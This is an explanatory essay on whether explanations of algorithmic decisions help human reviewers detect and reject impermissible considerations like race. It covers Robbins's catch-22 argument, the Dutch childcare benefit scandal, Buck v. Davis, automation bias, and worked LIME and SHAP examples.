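# Whether explanations of algorithmic decisions let people detect and reject impermissible considerations

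## How an explanation could let a person reject a decision

Banks, courts, employers and welfare offices use algorithms to rate people, for example on how likely a borrower is to default, how dangerous a convicted person is, or whether a benefit claim looks fraudulent. In high-stakes settings, the rating usually goes to a person who makes the final decision. Many of these algorithms acquired their behaviour from data, and even their developers cannot tell why one applicant scored higher than another. Research on explainable AI tries to supply these reasons. Part of its appeal is the hope that it will reduce discrimination, because a decision-maker who can see that ethnicity or appearance went into a rating can reject it.

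In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, the philosopher Scott Robbins (2019) uses a courtroom example to illustrate the hope that explanations will let people reject decisions based on impermissible considerations. A police officer tells the court that a criminal is high-risk, and the judge asks why. If the officer answers that the criminal, while in custody, threatened to do much more harm once free, the judge may accept the label and impose the maximum sentence. If the officer answers that the criminal has dark skin and looks menacing, one hopes the judge rejects the label. Likewise, if an algorithm labels the criminal high-risk because of race, the judge ought to know this so that they can reject the label.

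Robbins opposes making explainability a general requirement for AI, partly because anyone who can already tell good considerations from bad ones could write the good ones down as rules and do without machine learning. The argument still needs an account of what explanations would be for, and that account is useful even to readers who reject the conclusion.

### What the judge needs to know

Robbins appeals to *meaningful human control*, a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons that philosophers now use in several senses. In Robbins's sense, a person has meaningful human control if they can accept, disregard, challenge or overrule an algorithm's decision. Having a person sign the form isn't enough. A judge who sees only the words "high-risk" is free to disagree but has no basis for either agreeing or disagreeing.

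So the explanation has to reach the *reviewer*, the person who sees the output and can decide differently, rather than the person the decision concerns. A physician may be able to judge a heat map that marks the regions of a brain scan behind a tumour diagnosis, but the map is probably useless to the patient. If a high debt-to-income ratio counted against a loan application, a loan officer can tell whether the ratio was bad enough to justify that, which the rejected borrower can't easily do. Robbins grants that the borrower may deserve an explanation for other purposes, such as contesting a mistake, but that explanation doesn't give anyone control over the output.

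An explanation must also help a person tell permissible considerations from impermissible ones. In 2015 Google's image software labelled two young Black people as gorillas. Robbins doubts that anyone would have been satisfied to hear that features of the photograph correlated highly with training images in that category. A similar explanation in court would be that a criminal is high-risk because the criminal's data resemble the data of people whom someone had labelled high-risk. This could be true whether the label was based on threats or on skin colour, so it wouldn't help a judge who needs to know which. Robbins compares a child who has hit her brother. A parent who asks why she did it wants to hear that he took her favourite stuffed animal, not how her arm moved. The algorithm's track record doesn't explain its decision either, just as being the best heart surgeon in the world doesn't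 explain why a surgeon left a sponge inside a patient.

The explanation also has to give the real reasons for the decision. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) borrow a distinction from the philosophy of action. A normative reason is a fact that really does favour an action, while a motivating reason is whatever the agent acted on, sound or not. For example, people eat spinach for its iron, although spinach is not a good source of iron. Baum and colleagues want explanations to give motivating reasons, meaning the information that actually contributed to a recommendation. Otherwise, an officer could cite the threats in custody even though skin colour had settled the matter, and the judge would have no ground for refusing.

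A label can be correct and still rest on an impermissible consideration. Robbins imagines a chess player who makes the best move because it leaves the pieces looking more balanced. The move is fine, but nobody should take that player's advice on the next one. Similarly, an algorithm may correctly flag somebody as dangerous, but do so because of race. Checking that label against later events would confirm it without revealing that it was based on race.

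Some philosophers reply that accuracy is what matters, whether or not a decision is explained. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) surveys their theories. Under one of them, computational reliabilism, a system that scored criminality from photographs of faces might pass a technical accuracy test and still not count as reliable, because expert knowledge doesn't support facial structure as an indicator of crime. This condition bears directly on the case of the menacing-looking prisoner, but someone can apply it only if they know that the system used faces.

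### Direct use and proxies

An *impermissible consideration* is a factor that should not influence a particular decision, either because using it is unethical or because it is irrelevant. Robbins gives race and an astrological sign as examples, and height would be another in a loan decision. Many of the unethical factors are *protected characteristics*, attributes such as ethnicity, sex or age that the law forbids or limits as grounds for treating people differently.

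An impermissible factor affects a decision most plainly through *direct use*, where the factor is itself an input. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a model that the Dutch tax authorities adopted in 2013 to score applications for childcare benefits. One of its parameters was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants without Dutch nationality received higher risk scores. The authorities investigated the people the model selected and suspended their benefits. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), a civil servant had to review each flagged case by hand but received no information about why the score was high. A one-line explanation would have revealed the factor, but the civil servant might not have objected, since their own employer was using nationality as a risk factor.

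A *proxy* is a permitted input that carries information about a protected characteristic. Neighbourhood is the standard example. The campaign group Big Brother Watch lists both protected characteristics and proxies among the inputs to a British fraud-risk model made by the company Xantura. The listed inputs include gender, age and postcode profiles, one of which is called "Ethnicity Central" and covers areas with a high representation of non-white ethnic groups.

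Discrimination is harder to recognise when an explanation lists only proxies for race or gender. The running example in Baum and colleagues is Herbert, a hiring manager whose software recommends excluding April, a Black woman. Without an explanation, Herbert knows he is rejecting April but is in no position to know he is discriminating against her. If the explanation lists race and gender, he can see this at once. If it lists her college, her hobbies and her zip code, he has to recognise a historically Black college and a mostly Black neighbourhood, grow suspicious, and perhaps check how the software rated candidates with otherwise similar profiles. Baum and colleagues claim that explanations make this easier, but not that they guarantee it.

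### Readable models and post-hoc explanations

Some models are readable by design. They apply explicit rules written by programmers or add up a handful of weighted factors, so anyone with access can see what counts. But access can be withheld. Big Brother Watch describes the Xantura score as a sum of weighted factors, with weights that the supplier sets and keeps secret. Better explanation methods would not help in that case, because somebody would have to publish the weights.

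A large neural network is opaque even to people with full access to it, because it performs too many calculations to survey and each one means little to a human reader. The usual remedy is a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. One common form is the *feature attribution*, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. Another is the *counterfactual explanation*, which states what change in the inputs would have changed the output, for example that an applicant would have got the loan with a slightly higher income. Language models can also produce *stated reasoning*, which consists of reasons written before or after an answer.

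The property that matters in all of these explanations is *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation matches what influenced the output. With a readable model, people can read the rules that produced the output. A post-hoc explanation can leave out skin colour when it influenced the output, or list it when it didn't.

Researchers disagree about how faithful explanations can be. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* argues that the explanations people want for moral purposes are difficult, perhaps impossible, to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, is more hopeful, arguing that post-hoc methods let developers and users check whether race or gender unduly affected a classification. Developers can also test these methods, for instance by masking the inputs that an explanation highlights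 and checking whether the model's performance drops. Peters concedes that no single method is foolproof but points out that human minds are also opaque, and that irrelevant features can unconsciously sway a human classifier.

That last point is fair, and it is a problem for the courtroom example. Robbins's officer admits that skin colour influenced the decision. A real officer might sincerely cite the prisoner's demeanour without knowing that skin colour had shaped that impression, so a judge who questions a person is not quite as well placed as the example suggests.

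### From influence to correction

Suppose that an impermissible consideration has influenced an output. Five more things have to happen before an explanation puts the decision right. The explanation shows the factor, and the reviewer notices it, judges it impermissible and *overrides*, that is, makes a decision that departs from the recommendation. Finally, the new decision has to be free of the factor. If *p*₁ to *p*₅ are the chances of success at each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded, the chance of correction is their product:

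*P*(correction) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅

Take 80% for every step, a figure chosen purely for illustration. The product is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Out of 1,000 affected decisions, this many survive each step:

| Step | A way for it to fail | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation shows the factor | The method leaves it out | 800 |
| The reviewer notices it | The list is long and time is short | 640 |
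| The reviewer judges it impermissible | A proxy looks innocent | 512 |
| The reviewer overrides | The reviewer defers to the machine | 410 |
| The new decision is free of the factor | The reviewer shares the bias | 328 |

A perfect explanation method, with everything else unchanged, would raise the 33% only to 41%. To correct four cases in five, every step would have to work about 96% of the time. If four steps work 95% of the time and the fifth works only 20% of the time, 16% of cases are corrected. The product counts only corrected cases, so it leaves out sound recommendations that a reviewer rejects because an explanation misled them.

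Explanations mostly help with the upper rows. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that to oversee a system effectively, a person needs causal power (a real ability to change the system or its effects), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control (the ability to choose an action and carry it out) and fitting intentions. They list the system's understandability as an aid only to epistemic access. Even the best-informed reviewer can't stop a decision with a button that does nothing. A racist overseeing university admissions could use the override to push down applicants of colour whom the software had ranked highly. A reviewer who must file a report after each override, and expects to have no good justification to put in it, may let the output stand.

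Another problem is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. A related effect could undermine the case in the last row of the table. Sterz and colleagues describe how a high risk score acts as an anchor, drawing a judge's attention to information that fits it, so a judge who sets the label aside may still be influenced by it when reading the file.

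*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts the same four conditions and suggests that more motivating, satisfying work would make good intentions more likely. By contrast, Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) says that a human in the loop is not a sufficient safeguard against discrimination, and calls for a ban on risk profiling in law enforcement, migration and social security. Amnesty's 2021 report on the Dutch case had asked for, among other things, meaningful information for the people affected.

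A real court case resembles Robbins's example, with a human expert in place of the algorithm. In 1997 a Texas jury had to sentence Duane Buck for two murders, and Texas law allowed a death sentence only if prosecutors could show that he posed a future danger. Buck's own lawyers called a psychologist, Walter Quijano. According to Justia's *Buck v. Davis* (2017), Quijano thought Buck was unlikely to be dangerous, but also said in his report and testimony that being Black raised the statistical odds of violence. The jurors seemed conflicted, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Supreme Court Grants Relief to Texas Death Row Inmate Duane Buck*, and sentenced Buck to death after reviewing Quijano's report.

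The consideration was in writing, in front of the people who had the power to disregard it, so no one had to extract it from a black box. The case yields no percentage for the table because nobody knows how much weight each juror gave the remark, which the prosecutor had stressed in asking for death. But it shows that a reviewer can see the bad reason and still not reject the conclusion.

### At the moment, on appeal, or in an audit

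The Supreme Court ruled for Buck in 2017, by six votes to two. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority that the law "punishes people for what they do, not who they are," The New York Times reported. Buck had waited twenty years for a court to apply that principle, which Robbins's judge would have applied on the day of the decision.

A reviewer has control at the moment of decision if they can stop a bad recommendation before it takes effect. Baum and colleagues distinguish a human *in the loop*, who receives a recommendation and decides, from a human *on the loop*, who watches the system make decisions and can step in. Both need the explanation in time to act on it, and there may not be enough time when a self-driving car faces an emergency.

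An appeal starts after the decision, usually with the person it harmed. Buijsman treats appeal separately from immediate oversight because it corrects mistakes differently. The person affected has to learn the reasoning in order to argue against it. The Dutch parents who asked which information was false or which evidence was missing often got no answer.

An *audit* examines many decisions together. It might test for *demographic parity*, which means that groups receive favourable decisions at equal rates, and it needs no explanation of any single case. Buijsman reports the philosopher Maya Krishnan's argument that the distribution of outcomes is enough to identify bias, even in a model that nobody can explain. Some harms can be detected only by an audit. Robbins mentions software that classifies moles as malignant or benign and performs poorly on patients with dark skin. The software doesn't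 use skin colour as a consideration, so even a perfectly faithful explanation of one patient's diagnosis would contain nothing to object to. Detecting the problem requires measuring error rates across many patients.

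## Knowing which considerations are impermissible

A reviewer who reads that height counted against a loan applicant can object only if they know that height should not affect a loan decision. Robbins uses this point to argue against explainable AI and names the argument after Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22*. In the novel, an airman can stop flying bombing missions if he is insane, but he has to ask, and asking proves he is sane.

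### The catch

The argument covers decisions that require an explanation, such as refusing a loan. It has four steps:

1. If machine learning makes or recommends such a decision, a person must be able to check that the considerations behind it are acceptable.
2. A person can check this only if they already know which considerations are acceptable for that decision.
3. Anyone who knows which considerations are acceptable can write them into an ordinary program by hand.
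4. Anyone who can write that program doesn't need machine learning.

So explainable machine learning is useless if nobody can judge the explanations, and redundant if somebody can.

Robbins imagines a lender who spends millions on making an opaque loan algorithm's decisions explainable. The algorithm refuses one applicant for being short and living in a neighbourhood inhabited mainly by people with dark complexions, and a reviewer rejects that decision. It approves another for having low debts relative to savings and a high income relative to rent, and the reviewer accepts that decision. But a reviewer who can make these judgments evidently knows which of these considerations should count. The lender could have written a program that used the two ratios instead of spending millions on explanations.

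Robbins therefore wants to keep machine learning out of decisions that need an explanation and use it elsewhere. One use Robbins accepts is a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It is 93% accurate, against 73% for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster. Robbins argues it can't do harm, because a caller whose cardiac arrest it misses is no worse off than without it. In a footnote, Robbins concedes that operators might come to assume nothing is wrong unless the program raises the alarm.

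OsloMet's blog post *AI and explainability, a non-problem?* calls the catch-22 argument compelling and writes out the rule that would replace the loan algorithm: reject the application if the debt-to-income ratio exceeds 2, otherwise accept it. But a bank that knows debts matter still doesn't know whether the threshold should be 1.5, 2 or 3. It would probably find the threshold by checking which past borrowers repaid, and machine learning is meant to find such numbers in records.

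### Rejecting a reason without writing the rule

The reviewer can reject the first refusal knowing only that height and complexion must not count, but would need a complete list of the factors that may count, and a way to combine them, to replace the algorithm.

A person can know which considerations are impermissible and still be far from knowing which rule is right. Suppose a lender describes each applicant by ten permitted yes-or-no facts. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible applicants, and a rule must accept or refuse each one, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, a number with 309 digits. All of these rules ignore height and complexion. Common sense eliminates many of them, since extra debt shouldn't improve an applicant's chances, but it doesn't identify a single right one.

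Robbins could reply that knowing the acceptable considerations includes knowing how much weight each should get. Anyone who knows this can write the program, but a reviewer doesn't need to know it to reject a refusal based on height. If knowing just means recognising a bad reason on sight, reviewers do need that knowledge, but it isn't enough to write the program. The argument works only if the same knowledge is both necessary for checking a decision and sufficient for writing the program.

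Robbins accepts elsewhere that people can recognise things they can't put into rules. Doctors can identify malignant moles by sight but find it hard to say what one looks like. A judge may likewise recognise an impermissible reason without being able to state a rule that excludes it. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, grants that a user who saw "race" among the important features behind a loan refusal could reject the refusal on ethical grounds. The user could do this without a set of rules for which considerations are impermissible.

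A veto is worth less than full control, though. A reviewer who knows only which factors are forbidden can't endorse an explanation just because it contains none of them, since the permitted factors may still have absurd weights. After a veto, somebody also has to decide the application again. A loan officer can do that from the file, but then the algorithm has contributed nothing to the case.

The catch-22 leaves out a middle way between handwritten rules and an opaque model because Robbins aims it at deep learning. Some models learn from data but remain readable, and Babic and Cohen (2023) call these interpretable. A lender could choose the permitted ratios, let a learning method set their weights from repayment records, and read the resulting model before using it. Machine learning would still be useful even though people had chosen the considerations. Babic and Cohen warn that interpretable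 models are sometimes less accurate, but they prefer that trade-off to relying on the "fool's gold" of explanations for black boxes. The trade-off may be smaller than people often assume, since the empirical studies that Buijsman cites find no clear inverse relation between accuracy and explainability.

### Reasons the reviewer had not thought of

An explanation can also help someone whose list of good reasons is incomplete. In one version of Baum and colleagues' hiring story, Herbert, the manager, reads the applications himself and puts April among his top three because she has relevant experience, excellent grades from Yale and a useful foreign language. The software ranks her in the top ten but outside the top three. Herbert's reasons are good but not conclusive, so he should be open to changing his mind.

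The software may be biased against Black women. Or it may have detected that applicants with April's combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs, which would make those strengths a reason not to hire her. Without an explanation, Herbert can't tell which is true, so his choice to keep or drop April is arbitrary.

If the software did report the pattern, Herbert could weigh it against what he knows about the job. He couldn't have written it into a program beforehand, because he hadn't noticed it. So the catch-22 doesn't cover people like Herbert, who can judge a reason when they see it but couldn't have supplied it themselves.

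Baum and colleagues use the story to argue that people are morally responsible for an action only if they can know what they are doing under the relevant description. Someone who turns on a light and, by a freak accident, electrocutes a neighbour is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution. Similarly, Herbert isn't responsible for discrimination that he had no way of knowing about. Companies often put a human in the loop so that someone can answer for each decision, but Baum and colleagues argue that this fails without explanations. When Herbert and the software agree, the recommendation adds nothing. When they disagree and he is unsure, he can't know what he is doing if he follows the recommendation.

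Baum and colleagues want explanations to give the role and strength of each reason, because a list of factors wouldn't be enough. Herbert's assessment may differ from the software's on the facts, such as how much experience April has, or on what those facts count for. Suppose April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university. The software stops counting Yale in April's favour and also treats the bribe as evidence of poor character. Herbert, who in this variant has few scruples, also stops counting Yale but counts the bribe in her favour, because it suggests a rich and well-connected family. A counterfactual explanation would state that the software would have recommended April if there had been no bribe. Herbert couldn't tell from this whether the bribe counted against her, cancelled the value of the degree, or did both.

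They admit that their hiring software is unrealistically simple and that real systems may depend on thousands or even millions of parameters. They suggest building a simpler model that behaves like the original for similar applicants and identifying the reasons from that model. *The Reasons of AI Systems*, by Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, defends the underlying assumption that it can be fitting to explain an AI system's output by the system's own reasons.

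Robbins's 2025 paper contains an answer to Herbert's case. A hiring algorithm that names an important feature is like one more committee member proposing a criterion, and the others can reasonably ask why it matters. "People like April leave early" doesn't answer that question. Earlier Black women may have left because the company treated them badly, in which case the pattern would carry the old mistreatment into a new decision. Herbert would have to find that out for himself, but he would know what to ask, which he wouldn't with only a ranking.

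### Contested and unfamiliar factors

Ethnicity clearly belongs on a list of forbidden factors for lending, but age, address and gaps in employment are harder to classify. A flood insurer needs a house's address, while a lender who marks down the same address may in effect be marking down the ethnicity of the people who live there. Age might matter for a thirty-year mortgage but hardly at all for a loan due within months. A gap in employment could reflect unreliability or a year spent nursing a parent, and an explanation that reads "employment gap: minus 12 points" doesn't show which. So the list has to match each factor to a decision, and sometimes limit how much the factor may count.

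Competent people will disagree about such entries. Robbins's example is the h-index, a citation measure on which a score of 20 means that 20 of a researcher's papers have at least 20 citations each. Some hiring committees think it predicts future performance, while others would rather read a sample of the candidate's writing. If an explanation shows that an algorithm relied on the h-index, a reviewer from one committee will approve and a reviewer from another will object, so the candidate's chances depend on who reviews the decision.

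An organisation can settle disputes like this with a written policy. But a university that has decided against using the h-index can delete it from the inputs. The catch-22 then partly applies again, because people who have already decided what is impermissible have less need of an explanation. An explanation could still help them find proxies for the h-index, which would remain after it was deleted.

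Even an expert may be unable to judge whether an unfamiliar factor is acceptable. Robbins imagines a diagnostic algorithm that relies on a very specific eye colour. A doctor couldn't immediately tell whether this was acceptable. Researchers could test whether the colour is associated with the disease, and if it was, doctors could use the new sign themselves. Robbins counts this as a real benefit, but one of discovery rather than control. A doctor treating a patient before that research is done still has to act on a reason they can't evaluate.

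Testing the correlation also can show that a factor is relevant, but not that using it is ethical. Ethnicity might predict default in a lender's records, but using it would still be impermissible. A doctor could learn to accept eye colour as a factor in a diagnosis, but its use in a loan decision ought to worry a loan officer because eye colour varies with ancestry.

Herzog argues in *On the Ethical and Epistemological Utility of Explicable AI in Medicine* that explicable algorithms help scientific progress in the long run and also serve ethical ends such as autonomy and fairness, for instance through direct contact between patient and physician.

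### Outputs that people can check

By 2025 Robbins had moved from opposing a general requirement for explanations to making the broader claim that the explanations current methods can provide have no ethical value. The argument depends on whether people can check an output without an explanation.

Some outputs are *verifiable*. Anyone can look at a photograph to see whether it contains a cat, and a biopsy shows whether a mole is cancerous. Moves in a game are also verifiable, because the game ends in a win or a loss. Robbins argues that a doctor who can order a biopsy already has all the control that an explanation could give. Learning that the algorithm reacted to an edge pattern might interest researchers, but it wouldn't make the diagnosis safer.

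Other outputs are what Robbins calls *ideals*, such as "best candidate for the job", which nobody can verify. Even if the new employee does well, someone else in the pool might have done better, or the employee may have been a poor candidate who surprised everyone. That leaves only the considerations behind the choice to evaluate, so an explanation seems indispensable.

Robbins thinks that post-hoc methods can't show which considerations a model used. People use machine learning to find patterns they can't articulate, so nobody can check whether an explanation in human terms describes those patterns accurately. Robbins compares the method to an outside committee that sees the applications and the name of the person hired, and guesses the hiring committee's reasons without ever speaking to it. A veto over the use of race may not help either, because developers will usually have removed race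 from the inputs. The model may then rely on an address, a name or some combination of features that no human would recognise as a stand-in for race.

The biopsy example makes the claim about verifiable outputs look more secure than it is. Doctors order biopsies for moles that the algorithm flags, but a mole it wrongly classifies as harmless may never get one, so the check catches false alarms and misses the more dangerous mistakes. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Robbins's own 2019 example of an algorithm that correctly labels someone dangerous, but does so because of race. Verifying that label wouldn't make race an acceptable reason for it. The mole example may be so persuasive because edge patterns on a mole raise no such worry.

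Robbins shows that explanations can't guarantee that a model avoids every objectionable combination of features. A method that exposes some cases of discrimination still has some value, unless a clean result makes reviewers careless about the rest. Reviewers also can't assume that developers have removed the obvious factors, since the Dutch tax authorities used nationality as a direct input to their risk model.

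### Explanations for the sake of better outcomes

Defenders of opaque systems often say that only outcomes matter, and some, such as Maya Krishnan, add that outcome data are enough to reveal discrimination. Buijsman accepts for the sake of argument that only outcomes matter, and tries to show that this standard favours explanations anyway. In high-stakes settings, a person usually decides whether to act on the algorithm's output, so an accurate algorithm improves outcomes only if that person follows it when it is right and departs from it when it is wrong.

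People are bad at judging when to rely on an algorithm. Buijsman cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, saw the verdict of a system that was 86% accurate, and could then change their answers. They were right 53.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% for a group without the system, because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found the opposite problem, too much reliance, when he had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job candidates. Those with an 85% accurate assistant did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, and they spent less time and effort on the task.

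Buijsman thinks good explanations would help with both problems. A reviewer who sees that a system relies on sensible features has grounds to trust it over their own hunch, and a reviewer who can easily check an output is less likely to stop checking. Explanations would also help people correct mistakes later, because someone who accepts the facts but disputes the reasoning has to know what it was.

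However, Buijsman concedes that current methods fall short. In experiments, showing people feature attributions or counterfactuals improves their decisions little or not at all. Buijsman points out that participants also don't get better at predicting what the system will do, and infers that the methods failed to make the system understandable. If so, the studies reveal little about what real understanding would achieve. This is a reasonable reading, but it means that most of the benefit depends on future methods. The positive evidence comes from a few experiments, including some in which researchers tailored explanations to the task so that people could check the answer more easily.

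Buijsman doesn't conclude that institutions must give up opaque AI in high-stakes settings. The proposal is to avoid systems whose output is more or less the final decision, and to give AI jobs that leave people able to explain the decision without mentioning it. Buijsman gives three examples:

| Setting | What the AI does | Who can explain the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | Suggests hypotheses and further tests | The clinician, from the test results |
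| Breast cancer screening | Reads scans in place of a second radiologist, and a flag from either reader leads to further tests | The doctors who carry out the follow-up |
| Health insurance claims | Pays high-scoring claims automatically and passes on the rest | The employee who assesses a claim without the AI and rejects it |

This approach avoids the catch-22 because the clinician or employee never has to judge the algorithm's considerations. It works best for sepsis, where doctors already know how to interpret the tests.

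The insurance example is more troubling if the worry is discrimination. Suppose the score is lower for people from certain neighbourhoods. Their claims go to an employee who looks for problems, while similar claims from elsewhere are paid without human review. Each rejection may have a good reason, but the claimants would still have faced scrutiny because of where they live, and an explanation of the rejection wouldn't show this. The Dutch risk model did its damage in much the same way, by selecting whom officials would investigate.

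### Whether people meet the same standard

All of these proposals require algorithms to give reasons, which raises the question of whether people can give reasons for their own decisions. Robinson (2024) reports the view of Zerilli and colleagues that bias and motivated reasoning make human decisions at least as inscrutable as those of AI, and that critics of opaque algorithms therefore apply a double standard. Robinson contrasts this with the position of a House of Lords report that AI systems should not be used until they can fully explain their decisions. According to *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue that automated systems should meet a higher standard of transparency than people.

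In medicine, the charge of a double standard draws on the history of drugs. Doctors long prescribed aspirin and lithium without understanding how they worked, and the philosopher Alex John London argues that insisting on explanations over accuracy could harm patients. But a doctor who couldn't explain how lithium works could still explain why a particular patient was getting it. A lender using an opaque algorithm can't explain why it treated one applicant differently from another, and any impermissible consideration would be among those unknown reasons.

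Jocelyn Maclure has a different reply, which *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* examines. Maclure concedes that individuals reason badly and often opaquely, but points out that they don't decide alone. Courts and administrative reviews make people state their reasons in public and compensate for individuals' failings. Opaque algorithms have no equivalent, so Maclure would legally require organisations to be able to explain and justify algorithmic decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights and opportunities.

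The article answers that medical AI does pass through institutions. A tool may face clinical trials, a regulator's safety review and a decision about public funding, and each stage produces reasons for or against using it. This is a good answer for a hospital deciding whether to buy the tool, and regulators could refuse a tool that performs badly for some groups. It is a weaker answer to an individual's complaint. An appeal court examines what happened to a particular defendant, but a certificate for sentencing software wouldn't show whether race affected that defendant's sentence.

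Robbins would hold people and machines to the same standard, because the need for an explanation depends on the decision and not on who makes it. A child has to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she suddenly started dancing. Anyone, human or not, who makes a harmful decision and can't explain it does wrong. Buijsman adds that even imperfect human explanations are useful, because they give other people something to evaluate.

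Even a sincere human explanation may be false, and algorithms are in one respect easier to test than people. Someone with access to a loan algorithm can submit the same application twice, changing only the applicant's ethnicity, and compare the results, whereas a loan officer who has already seen the application can't judge it again as if for the first time. This is some reason to hold algorithms to a higher standard than people, at least where their owners allow the test.

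## How explanation methods credit a decision to its inputs

Submitting one loan application twice with different ethnicities reveals discrimination only if the algorithm takes ethnicity as an input. If it doesn't, ethnicity can still affect who gets a loan through a proxy, and whether a reviewer learns of this depends on how an explanation method divides the credit among the inputs. A very small model is enough to show how. Suppose a lender calculates risk like this:

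score = 2 × debt + 1 × neighbourhood

Debt is what the applicant owes as a multiple of annual income, and it averages 0.5. Neighbourhood is 0 or 1. The lender refuses anyone who scores above 2. The applicants belong to two ethnic groups of equal size, A and B. Debts are distributed the same way in both groups and both neighbourhoods, but 80% of group B and 20% of group A live in neighbourhood 1. The average score is therefore 1.8 in group B and 1.2 in group A, a gap of 0.6, even though ethnicity isn't an input and changing it alone never changes anyone's score.

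Nadia, an applicant from group B, lives in neighbourhood 1 and owes a full year's income. Her score is 3, twice the average of 1.5, so the lender refuses her. The scoring formula is short enough to understand without a post-hoc explanation, so readers can test each explanation by comparing it with the formula.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. A model may be too complicated to describe as a whole but still behave simply around a single case, just as a short stretch of a curve looks straight. LIME finds the straight line in four steps:

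1. Make many altered copies of the case. For Nadia, these would be applications with other debts or the other neighbourhood.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the outputs.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, using exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. A copy at distance σ gets a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance gets 0.02.
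4. Fit a linear model to the weighted outputs, using no more than *K* inputs.

LIME uses the coefficients of the fitted model as the explanation. Nadia's score is already linear, so LIME recovers the weights 2 and 1. Her reviewer sees two bars pointing towards refusal, a long one for debt and a shorter one for neighbourhood. If the lender added an ethnicity column that its own model ignored, the coefficient for ethnicity would be 0.

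The settings matter more when the model is curved. If risk rose steeply only for people owing more than a year's income, a small σ and a large σ would give different slopes for the same applicant. The limit *K* keeps the list short enough to read, but the list omits any input outside that limit.

LIME can expose an irrelevant consideration. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into atheism and Christianity with 94% accuracy. The classifier relied partly on the word "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them about atheism. A reviewer can see without any expertise that this word has nothing to do with religion.

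### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. The inputs join the team one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in the expected output when it joins. Because the order can matter, SHAP averages over all possible orders. The credit for input *i*, its *Shapley value*, is:

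φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that doesn't contain *i*. The value *v*(*S*) is the expected output for a person when only their inputs in *S* are known. The fraction with factorials is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

With nothing known about Nadia, the expected score is the average, 1.5. Adding her debt first raises it to 2.5, and then adding her neighbourhood raises it to 3. In the reverse order, the expected score rises to 2 and then to 3. Debt adds 1.0 and neighbourhood adds 0.5 in both orders, so those are their Shapley values. The reviewer sees a chart that starts at the average score and rises to Nadia's in two steps.

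These numbers differ from LIME's because LIME gives the slope for each input, while SHAP gives the input's share of the difference between this applicant's result and the average applicant's. An applicant with exactly average debt would get a SHAP value of 0 for debt, even though debt has the largest weight in the formula.

To calculate *v*(*S*), SHAP has to remove the inputs outside *S*, and most models can't run with blanks. "Removing" an input therefore means filling it with many possible values and averaging the outputs. There are two common ways to choose the values:

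- *Interventional* SHAP draws them from all applicants, regardless of what the known inputs are. *Interventional* is a slightly misleading name. As *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out, the intervention changes the numbers going into the model and not anything in the real world.
- *Conditional* SHAP draws them only from applicants who match the known inputs, so it respects correlations between inputs.

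The choice makes no difference to the two credits above, because debt and neighbourhood are unrelated. But suppose the lender adds ethnicity to the table that SHAP explains, while the model still ignores it. Interventional SHAP gives ethnicity a credit of 0, because replacing its value never changes the score, and neighbourhood keeps its 0.5.

Conditional SHAP takes into account that Nadia's membership of group B raises the chance that she lives in neighbourhood 1 from 50% to 80%. If ethnicity comes first, it gets 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and neighbourhood gets the remaining 0.2. If neighbourhood comes first, it gets the full 0.5, and ethnicity gets nothing. Averaging the two orders gives 0.35 for neighbourhood and 0.15 for ethnicity.

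### The case for removing inputs independently

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, but suggested treating the inputs as independent to make the calculation easier. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that the simplified version is correct and the original definition is wrong. They reason that an explanation should report what causes the output, and that a program's output is caused by the numbers fed into it. Interventional SHAP finds the effect of one number as an experimenter would, by setting it and leaving the others alone, so it requires no theory of how the factors are related outside the computer.

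Conditional SHAP can credit an input that the model ignores. For example, a model has two inputs that are always equal, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and it outputs the first and ignores the second. When both are 1, conditional SHAP splits the credit evenly, giving each input 0.25.

Nadia's case shows why that could mislead a reviewer. A group A applicant with the same debt and address also scores 3. Conditional SHAP credits ethnicity with +0.15 for Nadia and −0.15 for the other applicant, so they get different explanations for the same score. A reviewer could reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the model had penalised Nadia for her ethnicity and favoured the other applicant for theirs.

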